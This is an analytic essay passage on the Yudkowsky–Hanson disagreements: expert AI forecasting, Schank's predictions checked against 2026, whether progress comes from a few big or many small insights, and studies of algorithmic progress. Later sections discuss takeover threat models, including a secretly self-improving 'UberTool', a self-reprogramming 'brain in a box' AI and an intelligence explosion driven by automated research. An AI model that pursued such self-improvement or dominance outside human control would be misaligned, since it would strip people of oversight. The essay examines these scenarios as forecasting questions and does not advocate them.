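Yudkowsky spent his next two posts on the question. In "The Rhythm of Disagreement" he describes cases from his own life. He once found a real error in a book by Judea Pearl and sent in a correction. Pearl agreed about the error but said the correction was wrong too, and Yudkowsky took his word for it. He did worse with Thrun, who described a puzzle in which you open one of two envelopes of money and may then switch to the other. Thrun said that a random rule could give you a better than even chance of getting the larger sum, whatever the amounts. Yudkowsky said this was impossible, because randomness can't do useful work.

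Thrun's rule is to switch envelopes with a probability that falls as the amount you see rises. Suppose the envelopes contain $10 and $20, and you switch 60% of the time on seeing $10 and 30% of the time on seeing $20. You end up with the $20 in 60% of the cases where you open the $10 and 70% of the cases where you open the $20, or 65% overall. Yudkowsky had used a general principle to overrule an expert, and he resolved to give Thrun more credit next time. He had also dismissed Schank on a general principle, his prior that most long-range forecasters make things up.

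In "Principles of Disagreement", Yudkowsky says that at fifteen he believed only arguments count, not authority. He no longer believed this, and instead asked how likely it was that the other person knew something he didn't. He declined to go as far as applying a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which says that two perfect Bayesian reasoners with the same prior beliefs can't knowingly go on disagreeing. He didn't trust people enough, even Hanson, to treat them as such reasoners. He could recall one practical use of the idea. He and Bostrom found a stray $20 note after sharing a taxi, and put their chances of owning it at 20% and 15%. They split it in that proportion, $11.43 to $8.57.

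Hanson thought the pattern in these cases looked tribal, with Yudkowsky taking disagreement seriously mainly from people who already shared his views. A commenter called Unknown made the sharper objection that Yudkowsky had changed his mind about mathematical points he hadn't considered before, but never about a settled opinion. Unknown argued that Yudkowsky's surprise at learning that the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the singularity "vanishingly unlikely" should have moved his own estimate at least slightly. This seems right, and it applies to Schank too. But the old-timers' agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. As with Ann and Ben and the bridge, several reports add little if they all come from one source, and these men had watched many of the same projects fail.

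### How good experts are at forecasting AI

Armstrong and Sotala's study is relevant to how much deference Schank deserved. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had gathered 257 predictions about AI, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 that gave a timeline to a single date. Experts often disagreed by fifty years. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that experts expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the young Schank's promise of AI "within my lifetime" wasn't typical.

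Armstrong and Sotala think feedback explains much of this. A chess player soon learns which hunches were bad, but someone predicting AI decades ahead has to wait that long to find out. That undercuts Hanson's defence of Schank's wordless judgement, and also Yudkowsky, who had no more feedback than Schank.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a follow-up by Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), compares the experts who planned the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI research began, with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the field from outside. By any reasonable standard the experts should have been more reliable, but Dreyfus was right. This is encouraging for outsiders like Yudkowsky, although Dreyfus, unlike the experts, was pessimistic about AI.

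Experts' forecasts look better over short periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

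### Schank's forecast in December 2026

Schank died on 29 January 2023, aged 76, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Professor Emeritus Roger Schank Passes Away*. Most people would say that he was right about his own lifetime, but Norvig, whom Hanson had cited on Schank's side, might disagree. ChatGPT came out two months before Schank died, and later in 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, named it among the models that had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They meant that one model could deal with almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, work in dozens of languages and learn a new task from instructions. They compared such models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now counted as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its many limitations.

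Schank's prediction of Specialized Intelligences has fared worse. He expected a separate machine for each field, but the leading models of 2026 work across fields. In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like worlds without instructions. The model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between moves. It used fewer actions than the median human.

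Narrow products exist, and Brooks gives coding assistants as a successful example. He expects much of the work of the next decade to go into constraining language models so that they behave reliably. But developers now make such products by adapting general language models to one kind of work, whereas Schank expected narrow machines instead of general ones.

Brooks remains sceptical. In January 2026 he described AI and robotics as at peak popular hype. He doesn't expect a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, or one with a six-year-old's understanding of people before 2050. He left those dates unchanged in a mid-year update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, but thought his forecasts for robots that can get around ordinary homes might be too optimistic. These forecasts concern robots' bodies and lasting awareness as well as their reasoning, so Brooks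 and Norvig can both be right about the same machines.

Others disagree about whether AGI is already here. Johnson reported that four scholars at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that it is. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman said much the same after the release of GPT-6 Astra, but the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither had given a definition or a test. Constantin reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026) that Google DeepMind calls AGI close. The company's head, Demis Hassabis, expects human-level ability across a broad range of thinking within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

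Schank had ruled out traditional AI in his own lifetime and his grandson's. Whether that forecast has failed depends on the definition of AGI. It has already failed by Norvig's definition but not yet by Hassabis's, though it will fail by that one too by the end of 2029 if Hassabis is right about the timing.

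## The dispute with Robin Hanson over few large or many small innovations

Hanson trusted experienced researchers partly because he thought experience in AI teaches people how fast the field moves. On the old-timer view, people who have spent decades in the field know roughly how quickly small innovations accumulate and how many it will take to reach human-level performance. On the same view, people who look for big innovations mostly rediscover old ideas, which add little.

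Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights were missing, and that academic AI wouldn't find them because it rewards work that reliably produces results. He gave no number in the post, but in 2011 he guessed about ten, or perhaps only one or two that mattered, according to 1a3orn's *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a LessWrong review of the two men's predictions.

One reader commented that Hanson and Yudkowsky were both right, and that general AI would take a few big insights and many small improvements. Hanson had already suggested that human behaviour might need many small innovations plus a few big ones, and that AI researchers might already have all the big ones. Yudkowsky found this last suggestion very odd, because people in the field seemed too confused to have them all. So the two could agree that both kinds matter and still disagree about which kind was missing in 2008.

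Whether AI takes a few large innovations or many small ones affects how much warning people get. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson imagined that AI would arrive in a single lump after an average wait of two centuries. The chance of it arriving next year would then be one in 200, which he thought high enough to justify doing something now. If AI takes thousands of small steps, the wait will be close to the average and an early surprise is very unlikely.

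### The 1998 exchange

Yudkowsky and Hanson had been arguing about this for ten years. In September 1998, Yudkowsky, then 18, wrote on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for technological optimists, that the history of AI was a few big wins among a mass of useless failures. He named five wins, including neural networks and EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program that could revise its own rules of thumb.

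Hanson (1998) replied in *Singularity* that if skill at programming AI came down to half a dozen big insights, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good as anyone else. He considered this plainly false and concluded that most of the skill consists of little insights that take years to collect.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity*, replied the same day that the essential idea of general relativity can be stated in two sentences, though they take years to understand: gravity is a curvature of space-time, not a force, and an object in free fall follows a straight line through four dimensions. He then more or less wrote Hanson's page, with one sentence for each of his five wins. For neural networks, he wrote that many small elements can learn a pattern that nobody programmed in.

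Yudkowsky's example shows that an insight can be short and still hard to learn. But a student of relativity spends those years learning the physics and mathematics around the idea, and Yudkowsky agreed that science contains many small insights as well as a few large ones. His sentence about neural networks is still a fair summary of how modern AI works, but nobody could have built a language model from it in 1998, because they would have lacked the computing power, the training text and the later innovations.

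They also disagreed about Lenat. After EURISKO, Lenat decided that researchers had found most of the big wins, and he started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson drew the same lesson from Lenat's career. Yudkowsky replied that Lenat was wrong and that Cyc had failed at all its major goals.

Two weeks later Yudkowsky gave another reason to expect a sudden jump, which didn't depend on big wins. An AI that could design programs would improve itself, and this feedback would make even a smooth curve steep. Hanson (1998), in *AI big wins*, objected that people had long had positive feedback and redesigned AI systems without any break in the trend. Yudkowsky had also said that he differed from the usual overconfident youngster with one great idea because he had whole toolboxes. Hanson compared him to a gunslinger who expects to survive the winter because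 he owns so many guns.

### McCarthy's recipe

John McCarthy's joke recipe for AI (1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects) allows for both large and small innovations. Michael Faraday discovered much of what we know about electricity and magnetism by experiment, and James Clerk Maxwell turned it into equations. McCarthy therefore wanted more experimenters than theorists, plus a large engineering effort. He had once been more hopeful. Open Philanthropy (2016) cites Moravec's account that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

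*Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a LessWrong post about the habit of crediting large efforts to one brilliant person, says the Manhattan Project involved over 100,000 people. McCarthy's 0.3 of a Manhattan Project would be about 30,000 people. Yudkowsky removed them for security, leaving the equivalent of 1.7 scientists, mostly theorists.

The AI industry has developed more as Hanson expected. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spend billions of dollars on data-related costs alone, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends. The credits on Google's 2023 report on its PaLM 2 model also look more like Hanson's picture. 1a3orn counted 18 people listed under data, more than under model design but fewer than under infrastructure.

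Yudkowsky's criticism of AI research has held up better than the approach he recommended. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar problem, a loop in which researchers use the same benchmarks to judge and improve their systems, so the systems' abilities advance faster than anyone's understanding of them. But Yudkowsky expected such work to stall without new insight, and it has produced rapid progress.

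### Where the improvements came from

If Yudkowsky was right, a handful of changes should account for most of the improvement in AI methods since 2008. Hanson's view implies that the improvement should be spread over many changes, none of which matters much alone.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether progress in language models came from a few large innovations or many small ones. They measured each innovation by how much computing power it saves in reaching the same prediction error. They took a small modern transformer, put back the older version of one component at a time, and retrained it. Most of the innovations saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings, including those from switching from the older LSTM design to transformers, gave a factor of 21.7, but the innovations overlapped and together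 saved only a factor of 7.9.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained the transformer and the LSTM at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times at an easy error target to 29 times at a harder one. They extended the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,360 times over the LSTM. Because the gains multiply, counting doublings is the fair way to divide the credit.

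| Change | Saving in computing power | Doublings | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text (Chinchilla) | 3.7 times | 1.9 | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times | 1.4 | 12% |

Two changes thus account for 88% of the gain, which favors Yudkowsky. But that figure depends on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI's writer points out that the LSTM experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of the scale they were meant to describe. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two changes still accounted for most of the gain when they varied the difference between the two trends by 25% either way. They didn't run experiments on data or cover progress after 2023.

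It is also debatable whether the transformer counts as one insight. It combined attention, shortcut connections between layers and a way of keeping the numbers inside a network in a stable range, all of which other researchers had published in the previous three years. Hanson could call this a rearrangement of old ideas, but it was worth far more than the old-timer view allowed for.

Hanson has a stronger case on training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest computing budget, better data cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Much of the work on data consisted of collecting more of the web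 and filtering it more carefully.

These results don't contradict Gundlach's. Every recipe Patel and Han tested was already a transformer, and they gave each one its best balance of model size and amount of training text, so their tests couldn't detect either of the two big changes. They measured progress between big insights, where the patient work mattered more. They warn that careful filtering may help large models less, and that many model changes were valuable mainly because they allowed much larger training runs to work at all.

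Developers describe a similar mixture. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that companies often find savings of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and once in a while 10 times. About thirteen savings of 1.2 times multiply to one of 10 times. In other fields, the evidence supports Hanson's view. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of several areas, including chess, Go and physics simulation, which found mostly incremental improvements that formed a fairly smooth curve over the years.

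The transformer also shows how one large idea can produce gradual progress. Its advantage was modest on small machines and grew as companies bought more computing power, so results improved steadily for years after the idea appeared. This is a problem for Hanson's theory and also for Yudkowsky's plan, in which a few theorists with a blank sheet of paper and modest computers might find the right idea and not be able to tell how good it was.

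### How the question became the foom debate

In November 2008 Hanson turned the argument towards competition by imagining a company, UberTool, that improves its own tools in secret until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and linked text in 1968. Engelbart understood very early what computers would be good for and set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights aren't enough, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

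Hanson then listed factors that let the best competitor get far ahead, including "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices. Suppose sixteen teams each get any given choice right half the time. With four choices, some team will probably get all four right, twice the average of two. With a hundred, the best team will get about 59 right, against an average of 50. One project could therefore get far ahead more easily if progress depended on a few large insights.

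Yudkowsky accepted the whole list but put most weight on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this explained why Engelbart's team hadn't taken over while human brains had. On 8 December he wrote that he had exhausted himself on a walk the previous day trying to understand why he believed that so much of the AI problem depended on large insights, but he didn't give an answer.

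By 2011, when the two debated in person, Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. In this scenario, a small team would combine its own new insights with published ones and build an AI that could reprogram itself. He compared AI projects to separate species because each wrote its own code and took little from the others. Hanson compared the scenario to Captain Nemo inventing a whole submarine technology on an island with a few helpers.

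### Later verdicts

Yudkowsky has said that he came off better than Hanson. He cited AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that learned Go without studying any human games, and so without centuries of human knowledge. He also cited GPT-3, which he thought had a simpler design and a wider range than even he had argued for. 1a3orn searched the debate for a clear prediction that simple designs would have such range and couldn't find one. GPT-4 learned from a large share of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's view that accumulated human knowledge matters a great deal.

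Overall, 1a3orn gave Hanson a slight edge. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc was a dead end and that AI would come before computer copies of human brains. A LessWrong commenter, Zack_M_Davis, added that Hanson had expected AIs that could use Cyc well before AIs that could read ordinary writing, which language models clearly refuted. But Hanson was right that AI projects would converge on similar designs and share improvements, and he gave more weight to computing power.

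1a3orn also sided with Hanson on whether progress comes from few or many insights, citing OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. This is weak evidence because both models are transformers, so comparing them leaves out the biggest change, the transformer itself. One reader replied that the first system to reach a new level is often full of clumsy fixes, and that later versions need fewer. 1a3orn wrote before Gundlach and colleagues published their estimates, which favour Yudkowsky on this point.

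Hanson hadn't changed his mind by 2019. He said that most innovation consists of many small improvements, and cited as evidence that the most cited papers in any field receive only a small share of all citations. But citations are a poor measure of how much a paper improves a working system. He accepted that the Go program AlphaGo was a large innovation, but no larger than others of the previous seventy years. He thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, a forecast that looks much worse after the progress of the next seven years. He also said that large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view, and the transformer seems to be one.

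### Small leads and automated research

Epoch AI's writer notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months, while using less computing power for training. Hanson would have predicted this. If a secret insight could put one project far ahead, the best models should have a large lead over their rivals. However, such comparisons leave out any stronger models that companies have not released.

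Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such secrets in 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Private methods made a difference to small models, with some developers using computing power up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Among the best models, computing power explained 80–90% of performance. Computing power at the frontier had grown about 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry had improved efficiency 7.5-fold. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to computing power.

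But small leads so far don't rule out a much faster rise later. AI systems already write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of the research. The many small innovations Hanson describes came slowly because people had to find them one by one. Patel and Han relay AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could find many of the past improvements in data by trying things and measuring the results. A long list of small innovations might then take months instead of decades.

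Whether such a process speeds up or dies out depends on how much each round of improvement helps with the next. If doubling the research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software, every round is bigger than the last. Epoch AI's writer reports that published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of training data would slow the process without stopping it.

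Computing power may be a tighter limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that past improvements in methods have mostly helped very large training runs. If that continues, an automated laboratory could discover much better methods and still have to wait for enough computing power to use them. The advantage would then go to whoever owned the most machines. Hanson had put unequal resources first on his 2008 list of what lets one competitor pull ahead.
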